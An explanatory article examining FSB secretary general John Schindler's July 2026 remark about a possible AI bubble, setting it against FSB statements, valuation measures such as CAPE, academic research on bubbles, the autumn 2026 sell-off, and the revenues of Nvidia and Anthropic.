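# The Financial Stability Board secretary general's remark that the world may be in an AI bubble

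## What Schindler said, and what the Financial Stability Board is

In July 2026 John Schindler, secretary general of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told the news organisation Politico that markets might be showing the kind of exuberance over artificial intelligence that came before the dotcom crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. When Politico asked whether the industry had enough safeguards to stay stable if an AI bubble burst, he replied, "I do hope so." The G20, a forum of the world's large economies, set up the FSB in 2009 so that financial authorities could jointly monitor risks to the global financial system.

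Cyber Daily's *Financial Stability Board warns that we may be in an AI bubble* (2026) published long passages of the interview in English on 29 July. According to a Greek report from the same day, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σίντλερ (FSB): Μπορεί να είναι φούσκα η AI* (2026), Schindler spoke from his office in Basel, Switzerland. Translations of the interview vary slightly. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 rendered "I do hope so" as "I hope so", while the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul used something closer to "I hope with all my heart", which makes him sound much more anxious than the English does.

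Both reports of 29 July carry the remark, so accounts that place it in November 2026 date it too late. The trade site Risk.net published a separate interview with Schindler, *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), on 30 November. Its headline and summary line concern technology threats, stablecoins (crypto tokens that track the value of a currency) and modernising financial rulebooks, and do not mention a bubble.

### The interview, claim by claim

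Schindler first asked whether asset prices are appropriate, a question supervisors ask about any market. He told Politico that in the dotcom period, investors "very eager to catch the latest technology, the latest darling of the markets" had driven valuations to "some exuberance", and that the same had happened to house prices before 2008. He then said, "We might be seeing that now", the remark behind the headlines.

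"That" refers to exuberance. In the published quotations, Schindler uses the word "bubble" for house prices but never for AI. The phrase "AI bubble" comes from the question about safeguards and the reporters' own summaries. A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what the assets' future earnings can support, usually followed by a sharp fall. Exuberance describes the mood of buyers, who can be exuberant without creating a bubble if the companies later earn what they hoped for.

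Economists cannot observe future earnings while prices are still rising, so they look for symptoms of a bubble. Adrian (2026), an official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) writing for the European Central Bank's forum on central banking, proposed that in a bubble, market discipline weakens broadly and prices rise indiscriminately across a whole sector. Adrian thought the present episode did not, so far, look like a classic bubble by that test, because some chipmakers' shares had stayed very high while parts of the software industry had sold off sharply. In the published quotations, Schindler compared three episodes but offered no test for a bubble.

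The comparison is also only partial. The dotcom crash mainly hurt shareholders, while the housing collapse hurt lenders and, through them, the banking system, which is why it became a world crisis. Schindler compared how the two episodes began, with buyers chasing a favourite, but did not say which ending he thought AI shares might have. That depends on how much of the buying and building is funded by borrowing, which his later answers address more directly than his famous one.

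Schindler said valuations looked "quite up for the markets, overall, and for some of these companies", and that the FSB was monitoring and discussing them. But he also said "I'm not a stockmarket prognosticator", and that he could not tell how much further they would go or "whether they're justified or not". Taken literally, this leaves open whether there is a bubble, since a bubble means that prices are not justified.

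Schindler spoke during a sell-off, which makes his "might" less daring than it would have been at a market peak. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the most valuable chip companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value that week, and Nvidia alone had lost $238 billion since the previous Friday's close. Cyber Daily also mentioned the valuation Sam Altman wanted for OpenAI and the slump in SpaceX's shares after their June listing, but it did not quote Schindler on either.

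Asked about safeguards, Schindler said banks had "largely proven pretty resilient to shocks" since 2008. He was less sure about nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds, investment funds, private lenders, insurers and pension funds. He said the nonbank sector is much larger than it was in 2008 and regulators have less control over it. There could be "build-ups of risk" in parts of the sector that the FSB finds harder to assess, so he couldn't "say it will all be fine."

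Schindler was admitting that the authorities might be unable to see dangerous positions at nonbanks, not reporting that anyone had found them. The FSB's own work supports him: when its members met in London on 1 June, eight weeks before the interview, a task force on nonbank data told them about the difficulty of tracking borrowed positions in government bond markets (FSB, 2026). Missing data is a good reason to withhold reassurance, but it doesn't show much about how large the danger is.

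The interview then turned to leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy more assets than one could otherwise afford, which enlarges both gains and losses. Cyber Daily presented the passage as a criticism of AI firms for acquiring assets with debt, while the Greek and Romanian reports described something milder, an FSB inquiry into how much leverage firms use to buy AI assets. Schindler's example doesn't fit either version very well, since it concerned ordinary households who borrow ten times their own money to buy shares. It is therefore unclear from the interview whether he was worried about companies that borrow to build AI or investors who borrow to buy a stake in it, and the two kinds of debt can go wrong in different ways.

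The Greek and Romanian versions include a passage, missing from Cyber Daily, in which Schindler played down the wider risks. He explained that the FSB's job is to think of everything that can go wrong and how to make it better, and that AI valuations are just one of those things. A warning from people whose job is to look for risks carries less information than the same warning from someone who seldom gives one. But Schindler also declined Politico's invitation to say the safeguards were sufficient.

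### The board, its chair and its secretary general

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its members also include international institutions such as the IMF, the bodies that write global standards for banking, insurance and securities, and committees of central bank experts. Six regional groups connect it with about 70 further jurisdictions. Members compare their observations, agree on weak points in the financial system and draw up recommendations.

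FSB members cannot make one another carry out its recommendations. The FSB does not supervise banks, hold a rescue fund or pass laws; each government decides whether and when to turn an agreed recommendation into a national rule. The FSB can check on progress and publish the result. Its October 2025 review of crypto regulation is typical. The FSB made more recommendations after finding that members had moved ahead with rules for crypto assets in general, but had done less about stablecoins used across many countries and had left gaps and inconsistencies, as PYMNTS's *FSB Sharpens Focus on Stablecoins and NBFI, Saying They Raise Vulnerabilities* reports.

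In March 2026, alongside its annual report, the FSB (2026) announced that the next phase of a strategic review, led by its former chair Randal Quarles, would look for the causes of a slowdown in implementing G20 reforms. Schindler's "I do hope so" is therefore more literal than it first sounds, since the FSB can urge its members to adopt safeguards but cannot impose them.

Public statements under the FSB's name come from three sources, which carry different weight. The plenary, the meeting of the members, is the FSB's decision-making body. It works by consensus, so a concern appears in its published account only if officials from Washington, Beijing, Frankfurt and Tokyo did not block it. The plenary also approves the yearly work programme.

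The FSB's chair is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who succeeded the Dutch central banker Klaas Knot on 1 July 2025. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2025) set out his priorities, including better surveillance of risks. The chair sends such letters before G20 meetings, and they are the main way the FSB's concerns reach finance ministers.

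The secretary general runs the permanent staff, who work in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. In that role, Schindler sees the members' data and hears their arguments, but he is their official and does not decide for them.

Schindler's remark to Politico does not necessarily reflect the FSB's view. When Bailey launched an FSB report on nonbank leverage in July 2025, the FSB (2025) attached a notice to his speech saying that the views were his as chair and did not necessarily reflect those of the FSB or its members. If that applies to the chair's prepared speech, it applies at least as much to the secretary general's answers to a reporter. Cyber Daily's headline nevertheless attributed the warning to the FSB. The members have never publicly agreed on such a statement, and the word "bubble" does not appear in the FSB's releases on its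 Riyadh and London meetings or on Bailey's letter of August 2026.

Schindler was not alone in his concern. Bailey had warned several times of a possible fall in AI share prices, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος noted, and AI had worried FSB members for most of a year. The remark is best read as an informed official's loose paraphrase of a concern that the FSB expresses formally in drier language.

### From prices to borrowing to repayment

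The FSB's official wording has changed over twelve months. At the Riyadh plenary of 18–19 November 2025, the concern about AI was about prices. Members pointed to "historically stretched asset valuations, particularly in AI-related securities" and to the possibility of sharp corrections, the FSB (2025) reported. A correction is a marked fall in prices after a long rise. Officials call it disorderly when forced selling speeds it up, as when investors must sell to repay loans and push prices lower still.

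In Riyadh, members also discussed borrowing, but they did not link it to AI. They talked about nonbanks that trade government bonds with large amounts of borrowed money, and about private credit, which consists of loans that funds and other nonbanks make to companies and that do not trade on public markets. Private credit used to go mostly to medium-sized businesses, with money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers. Larger companies now borrow this way too, and small investors can increasingly put money in, according to slides that Hiebert (2026) prepared for a keynote in June 2026. Members acknowledged that private credit improves access to credit, but they were concerned about how fast it had grown, how little outsiders can see of it and how closely it is now tied to banks.

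The published account of the London meeting the following June no longer singled out AI companies' shares. Members still found asset prices high and risk premiums low, meaning that investors were accepting little extra return for holding risky assets. They discussed AI as a cyber threat, after developers had unveiled powerful new models, and as a tool that financial firms were adopting. Members judged the financial system resilient overall but worried that several shocks might arrive at once. In his July interview, Schindler was more pointed about AI valuations than the latest text his members had agreed.

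Bailey (2026) returned to the subject a month after the interview, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He told ministers who were about to meet in Asheville, North Carolina, that markets remained open to a disorderly correction that could spread across borders. He cited stretched valuations, particularly AI-related ones, and added a warning about leverage, which Richter (2026) quotes at length in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*. The issue was "not simply that investors are borrowing more", Bailey wrote, but that leverage was "interacting with high valuations and market concentration" in a way that could make a future fall worse. He wrote that leverage reinforces rising markets and intensifies declines once sentiment turns, "as recent weeks have demonstrated", referring to a fall in markets that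 had occurred by the end of August.

He specified where the leverage is. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists the growing use of leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily movement of a share or an index; strategies that buy whatever has been rising; and the larger presence of hedge funds in the stock market. Some of those hedge funds also hold leveraged positions in government debt, so losses on shares could force them to sell bonds. Stretched AI prices and leveraged bond trading were separate items in Riyadh, but Bailey's letter connects them through these funds.

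Bailey also pointed to rising cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that run the largest cloud data centres. Much of this is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. Such deals link the companies' finances, so trouble at one spreads quickly to the others.

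The letter was only partly a warning about AI shares, since much of what it said about AI concerned cyber attacks. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that the focus on AI was a departure from Bailey's previous two letters, which dealt with the Middle East conflict and private credit. When the FSB (2026) announced the letter, it led with the risk that the most advanced AI models pose to computer systems, and its summary put leverage third.

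The members met again in Basel on 16–17 November 2026, and this time they discussed the debt used to pay for AI investment. They observed that companies were issuing this debt at a rapidly growing rate, and that if AI valuations or revenues fell short of expectations, the borrowers could face heavy repayment burdens and some might default. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), a Japanese report on the meeting, contrasts this concern about whether borrowers could pay with the concern in Riyadh a year earlier, which was the level of prices. Members also noted that government bond yields were at their highest in decades, which raises borrowing costs for states. They expected AI to bring large gains in productivity and growth, and they described the financial system as resilient, much as they had in June. The priorities for 2027 include AI, stablecoins, nonbanks and cross-border payments.

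The stated worry began with prices and has since grown to include borrowing and then repayment. Bailey still listed stretched valuations in August, and a fall in valuations was cited in Basel as one of the events that could cause defaults.

The concern has also shifted to a different kind of borrower. Bailey's letter was mainly about investors who borrow to hold shares. If prices drop, their lenders can demand more collateral within days, and they may have to sell even if the companies they own are doing well. In Basel, the members were thinking of businesses that borrow to build. A business with long-term loans can withstand a bad month on the stock market, but not years in which customers pay less for AI than was expected when the loans were made. Schindler's comparison with the dotcom period and the housing boom covers both kinds of borrowing without distinguishing between them, which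 he had no need to do in July. How bad a fall would be depends heavily on which group has borrowed more, and from whom.

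## The case that AI shares are overpriced

People who expect AI share prices to fall argue that investors are paying nearly as much for each dollar of US company profit as they did at the height of the dotcom boom, which makes sense only if profits grow quickly for many years. They add that part of today's profit comes from the boom itself, because chipmakers' earnings depend on heavy spending by cloud companies and AI developers. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026) reports that this spending had pushed cash flow below zero at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by the third quarter of 2026. If the spending paused, profits would shrink, and so would the expectations based on them. This is their answer to the common defence that AI's leading suppliers, unlike many dotcom companies, make real money.

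### Price against ten years of profit

The main evidence on price is the CAPE ratio (cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio), which the economist Robert Shiller developed. For the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, the formula is:

CAPE = index level ÷ average yearly earnings over the past ten years

Both prices and earnings are adjusted for inflation. If the index stands at 7,000 and its companies earned an average of 175 a year in today's money, CAPE is 40. CAPE uses average earnings because, as Fortune (2021) explained, profits are too erratic for one year to be a good guide. A recession depresses earnings and makes shares look expensive just before profits recover, while an unsustainable boom in earnings makes shares look cheap.

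*S&P 500 Bewertung* (2026), a German market report, puts CAPE at 40.1 in October 2026, its sixth month in a row above 40, and provisionally at 39.4 in November. The record is 44.2, from December 1999, and the median since 1881 is 16.6. CAPE has been higher than this autumn only in months around 1999–2000 and in 2025–26. *Above-Average Returns* (Roberts, 2026) gives a slightly higher October figure of 41.04.

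A CAPE of 40 means a buyer gets 2.5 cents of average past profit for each dollar invested. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Bank of England found this yield close to its lowest in 25 years and comparable to its level at the dotcom peak. By contrast, a ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The comparison overstates the bond's advantage, since company profits tend to rise with inflation and the payments on an ordinary bond do not.

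Roberts, an investment adviser, used CAPE to work out where shareholders' recent gains had come from. Since the end of 2009 the S&P 500 has returned 11.41% a year after inflation, against a long-run average of 6.72%. Roberts attributes 4.33 percentage points of that to the doubling of CAPE, which means buyers now pay twice as much for the same smoothed profit. Without the doubling, the return would have been about 7%, close to the long-run average. CAPE would have to pass 83 to add as much to returns over the next sixteen years.

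After months with a CAPE of 40 or more, the S&P 500 lost an average of 3% over one year, 19% over two and 30% over three, according to Motley Fool figures reproduced in *S&P 500 Bewertung*. But nearly all of those months fell during the dotcom bubble, so they amount to little more than one observation. In Roberts's longer record, 140 of the 164 months with a CAPE of at least 25 came before a decade of below-average returns. Neighbouring months share most of the decade that follows them, so these also amount to only a few separate trials. The 24 exceptions all fall between 2014 and 2016, among the most recent starting points for which a full decade has passed.

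CAPE is also poor at timing. It passed 30 in July 2017, and US shares have since earned about 11% a year after inflation. Fortune (2024) reported that the S&P 500 gained 21% between CAPE's peak in November 2021 and September 2024, and that some fund managers had lost faith in the measure. Dimensional, a fund manager, advises investors to ignore bearish forecasts that rest on CAPE alone. The middle position in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) fits this record better: a high CAPE points to lower long-term returns but doesn't signal an imminent crash.

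Another problem with the ten-year average is that it lags when profits grow fast. At the start of December the S&P 500 traded at 19.5 times the past year's earnings, in line with its 30-year average, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* by the Reuters columnist McGeever (2026). With a CAPE of 39, that implies companies are now earning roughly double their ten-year average. Shares looked cheaper still against forecasts. On 5 November the index stood at 17.7 times the coming year's expected earnings, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Looks Cheaper Than It Has in Over 3 Years* (2026). Whether the market is expensive therefore depends on whether current profits will last. Bears reply that shares always look cheap against boom-time profits, which is why Shiller averaged profits over ten years.

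CAPE covers the whole S&P 500, so it measures AI shares only indirectly, but it is relevant to them because they now make up so much of the index. Companies connected with AI account for slightly more than half its value, and the ten largest companies of any kind for 41%, according to Bank of England figures in Aktuálně.cz's *Britská centrální banka varovala před riziky investic do AI pro finanční trhy*. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had already noted that a narrow set of AI-related companies was driving up share prices and making some indices more concentrated, though it attributed part of the rise to good earnings news.

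At these weights, a 30% fall in the AI half of the index would take 15% off the whole, even if every other share held its price. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported an example of this effect on 4 December, when the S&P 500 fell 1.5% although more of its shares rose than fell. Someone who buys an index fund to spread risk across 500 companies is therefore putting about half the money into AI shares.

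### Why a small change in expected growth moves prices so much

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms. It added that circular financing makes the underlying demand for their products hard to gauge. A textbook formula shows why prices that depend on ambitious expectations are fragile.

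Suppose a company pays all its earnings to shareholders, those earnings grow at a rate g every year forever, and investors require a yearly return of r. If next year's earnings are E, they are worth E/(1+r) today. The following year's are worth E(1+g)/(1+r)², and so on. If r is larger than g, these values add up to E/(r−g), so the price divided by next year's earnings is 1/(r−g).

| Required return (r) | Expected growth (g) | Price ÷ next year's earnings | Change in price |
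|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33 | starting point |
| 8% | 4% | 25 | −25% |
| 9% | 5% | 25 | −25% |
| 9% | 4% | 20 | −40% |
| 8% | 6% | 50 | +50% |

If investors come to expect growth of 4% instead of 5%, the price falls by a quarter, even though the company's current earnings haven't changed. For a slow-growing company, the same one-point drop in expected growth, from 1% to zero, lowers the ratio from 14.3 to 12.5 and the price by only an eighth. Real companies don't grow at a constant rate forever, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two companies.

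Higher interest rates can hurt share prices as much as lower growth can, because they tend to raise the return investors require. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate in September 2026 for the first time since 2023, and in early December traders put the chance of another rise that month at about 95%.

The same arithmetic can justify a high price. An investor who thinks growth of 4% and growth of 6% are equally likely should value the share at the average of 25 and 50 times earnings, which is 37.5, while an investor certain of 5% would pay only 33. Uncertainty about growth can therefore raise a share's price even when investors are rational, but if growth turns out to be 4%, the price falls by a third.

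### What earlier technologies did to share prices

In August 2026, five ECB economists published *The AI boom*, a blog post centred on this kind of uncertainty (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that a correction in share prices is likely, but said this was their own view and not necessarily the bank's. They pointed to the railways in the nineteenth century, electricity and radio in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. Each technology transformed the economy, and the shares of companies that adopted it soared and then fell sharply.

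Their first explanation doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. They suggest that Nvidia's share price has risen 20-fold since 2022 because investors saw a chance that it would become the next Google. Shareholders can lose only the money they invested, while the possible gain is very hard to put a limit on. Early on, the technology's failure would hurt few people, and investors can protect themselves by also owning other things. Once the whole economy uses the technology, its failure would hurt everyone and owning other things would no longer protect investors, so they demand a higher return for the risk. For example, adoption may raise expected growth from 5% to 5.5% but the required return from 8% to 9%. The price then falls from 33 to about 29 times earnings, even though the news about the technology was good.

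Andersson and colleagues' second explanation is that overconfident buyers push prices higher than companies' potential earnings can justify. When that confidence fades, prices drop, perhaps even further than in the first case. They cite Scheinkman's book *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* (2014) and a 2007 article by Hong and Stein on disagreement among investors. They argue that the case for expecting a correction holds whichever explanation is true, because both end in one.

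The first explanation comes from Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). The paper won a finance prize and was the subject of a conference in October 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). Pástor and Veronesi model an economy in which a new technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Adopting it everywhere at once would be too risky, so people try it on a small scale and learn from the results. They switch the whole economy over only if the expected gain passes a threshold, which is higher when switching is costly, when much uncertainty remains and when people dislike risk. As the switch becomes more likely, good news about productivity pushes share prices up, while the growing economy-wide risk pushes them down. The good news has the stronger effect at first and the risk does later, so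 prices rise and then fall.

Pástor and Veronesi then compared the model with two periods in US history. In the internet boom, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose and fell much more than shares on the older exchanges, and both reached bottom in 2002. Between 1997 and 2002 Nasdaq's beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market as a whole, doubled, and its volatility tripled. US productivity growth sped up after 2002, which fits the model if companies had by then adopted the internet on a large scale. The beta of railway shares also rose sharply in the 1850s. These shares fell further than others in the period up to 1857, soon after the railways had begun to expand west of the Mississippi.

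Pástor and Veronesi's work is good evidence that a boom and bust can happen without irrational investors, but weaker evidence that one is coming. They trace part of the boom-and-bust pattern to hindsight, because researchers study technologies they know succeeded, while investors at the time could not know which would. In the model, investors never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return for their risk.

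That is a problem for Andersson and colleagues' claim that one should expect a correction even if today's prices are rational. If prices are rational in Pástor and Veronesi's sense, they already allow for the chance of a fall, and a buyer should still expect to make money. Their paper supports a more modest claim, that a large fall as AI comes into widespread use would be unsurprising and would not prove that investors had been foolish. Andersson and colleagues concede that nobody can know when a correction will come and that prices could rise much further first, perhaps so far that they stay above today's level even after it.

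### Whether anyone can recognise a bubble in advance

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He is the best-known advocate of the efficient-markets view, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and says nobody has found a statistical way to identify one. He often points out that Shiller first called attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and that they then doubled before falling.

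In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's claim on US industries from 1926 to 2014. They looked for every case in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 of them were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years.

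Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained an average of 7% in the year after the run-up and nothing over two years, and neither figure is statistically different from zero. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

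The risk of a crash, however, was partly predictable. When an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, the chance of a crash in the next two was 20%. At 100 points it was 53%, and at 150 points it was 80%. Knowing this would not have brought an investor large profits, because the industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average before peaking about six months later.

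Greenwood and colleagues also found that a run-up was more likely to end in a crash when volatility was rising, companies were issuing many new shares, the price was accelerating and newer companies had made especially large gains. Fast sales growth did not help to distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't in the US data, though it had some predictive power abroad. Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is therefore less reassuring than it may sound.

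Forty cases is a small sample, and some of them overlap because four of the industries were part of the same dotcom boom. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in other countries, where 53 of 107 run-ups were followed by a crash, almost the same share as in the United States. Many of those run-ups were also part of the same worldwide booms, so this sample contains fewer than 107 independent cases.

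AI shares don't clearly meet the test. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, rose about 90% from its low in April 2025 to its high in October 2026, based on levels reported in The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). That is below the threshold even before subtracting the wider market's rise. Chipmakers alone may well have passed it. Newer companies have also been selling shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, made its stock market debut in November. But one listing, however large, does not show that issuance is unusually high across the industry.

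McGeever describes a newer study in which academics from Cambridge University and London Business School used language models to look for signs of bubbles in 795,964 articles from 170 years of *The Economist*. They put the probability that US shares were in a bubble at the end of September 2026 at up to 97%, higher than at the dotcom peak. But the articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, and such collapses happened about 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings did tend to come before one or two years of poor returns on Nasdaq, although McGeever suspects that the long slump after the dotcom crash partly explains this.

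Professional investors have not done much better at acting on such signs. Hedge funds bought technology shares during the dotcom bubble instead of betting against them, according to research that The Evidence-Based Investor summarises. Greenwood and colleagues found that shares in an industry heading for a crash typically rise by another 30% first, which makes the funds' choice easier to understand.

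### The falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the exchange, reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen 18% and lost about $8.7 trillion, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year*. Nvidia had fallen 47.5%, a loss of $2.7 trillion. Five days later the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market, before it recovered some of the loss. 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg, reported that six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of that index's decline and Nvidia alone for about 23%.

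At the start of December an index of semiconductor shares was down 45% from its peak, more than the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. Shares in Oracle, a software company that has become a large builder of data centres, had fallen 70% in a little over a year. The wider market had not crashed. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, about 7% below its October record but up 6.6% on the year, according to the closing figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

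These falls had several causes, so they do not by themselves prove that AI shares had been overpriced. Nvidia had troubles of its own, including Jensen Huang's resignation and return as chief executive, an investigation into its accounting, and questions about how its chips had reached China. Opponents of new data centres won several races in the US elections in early November, and interest rates were rising. But investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on it, and a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind target set off another drop on 4 December, when Nvidia lost 7.8%.

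Nvidia's revenue was still growing strongly while its shares fell, so the fall reflected investors' expectations, or the return they required, more than the company's current earnings. In the formula above, a drop in expected growth from 5% to about 2.3% is enough to cut a share's price by 47.5%, from 33 times earnings to 17.5 times.

Even after the falls, the Bank of England judged in late November that valuations remained "stretched" on some measures, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Yet, compared with forecast earnings, US technology shares had started 20 November at their cheapest since March 2020, and Nvidia was at its cheapest since 2002. The sell-off went too far if those forecasts are right, but if they are too high, the shares only look cheap and prices may fall further when analysts cut the forecasts.

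## The case that AI companies can earn what their prices assume

Investors who think AI shares are fairly priced point first to current demand. The main supplier of AI chips is extremely profitable, businesses buy far more AI than they did a year ago, and computing capacity is so scarce that developers pay extra to get it quickly. The technology also keeps improving, which brings in new sales. If revenue keeps growing at close to its recent pace for a few more years, the forecasts behind today's prices will look reasonable.

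### What customers are paying now

Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Data-centre equipment brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue.

Nvidia's customer base is also widening. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that sales to hyperscalers rose 71% in a year to $60.1 billion, while data-centre sales to all other customers, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. This shows Nvidia's confidence, but the commitment would hurt the company if orders fell. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that Nvidia expects revenue of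 about $130 billion next quarter and a gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products) of 71% to 72%, down from 74.8%.

Nvidia's profit is a weaker guide to what AI earns than it looks, because Nvidia and its customers account for chip purchases differently. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records the whole sale at once. The buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, so if it expects to use them for five years, it deducts $2 billion a year as depreciation. While spending climbs, the industry's combined profits therefore include all of the sellers' gains but only a small part of the buyers' costs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into capital spending from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. Spread over five years, that spending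 would reduce profit by only about $10.5 billion a quarter.

The cloud companies are growing quickly too. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon's cloud division increased its sales by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that well over half of the division's AI revenue already comes from inference, which means running finished models for users. This is encouraging because inference is closer to everyday use than training, which developers pay for in the hope of later sales.

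Anthropic's accounts come closest to showing what the final customers spend. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes both figures from the company's updated prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

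In the same quarter, however, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its quarter-on-quarter growth also fell, from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Two items account for most of the operating loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under multi-year ones, and it took a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, shows a margin of 15%, down from 19%. That measure overstates profitability, since a company that stopped paying staff in shares would have to pay them more in cash. The much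 larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business, because most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares.

The slowdown in growth is harder to explain away. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned investors it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. But growth does not seem to have slowed further in October. Run-rate revenue, the current pace of sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion that month, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is a 14% increase, which would compound to 48% over three months, though this is only one month of data.

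The high price of short-term computing also supports the optimists' case. In a glut, owners of idle machines would rent them out cheaply, and capacity at short notice would cost less than under a long contract. Anthropic had to pay more for short-notice capacity. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. There could still be a glut once the data centres now under construction open.

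### How much growth Anthropic's price requires

PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify the $965 billion valuation from its funding round in May. PitchBook inferred from data on computing that the margin was already about 44% in the second quarter. It calculated that Anthropic's fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if the margin fell below 35%.

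When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the market valued the company at about $2 trillion, roughly twice the valuation PitchBook examined, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the same margins and ratio of price to 2030 revenue, the first day's buyers were counting on roughly $700 billion to $900 billion in revenue that year.

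Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Goldman Sachs projects more than $600 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2030. Revenue would have to grow about 84% a year for four years from the $52 billion Goldman expects for 2026. Goldman also expects operating losses to peak at about $40 billion in 2027 and free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to turn positive only in 2030. Goldman was the lead bank selling the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But its 2026 figure looks slightly low, because it leaves less than $19 billion for the final quarter, when October's pace would bring in about $20 billion even without further growth.

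### When suppliers pay their own customers

Some of the demand for chips and computing comes from companies that the sellers have helped to fund. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $121 billion is for Google's cloud. At least $110 billion will go to Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and resell its models.

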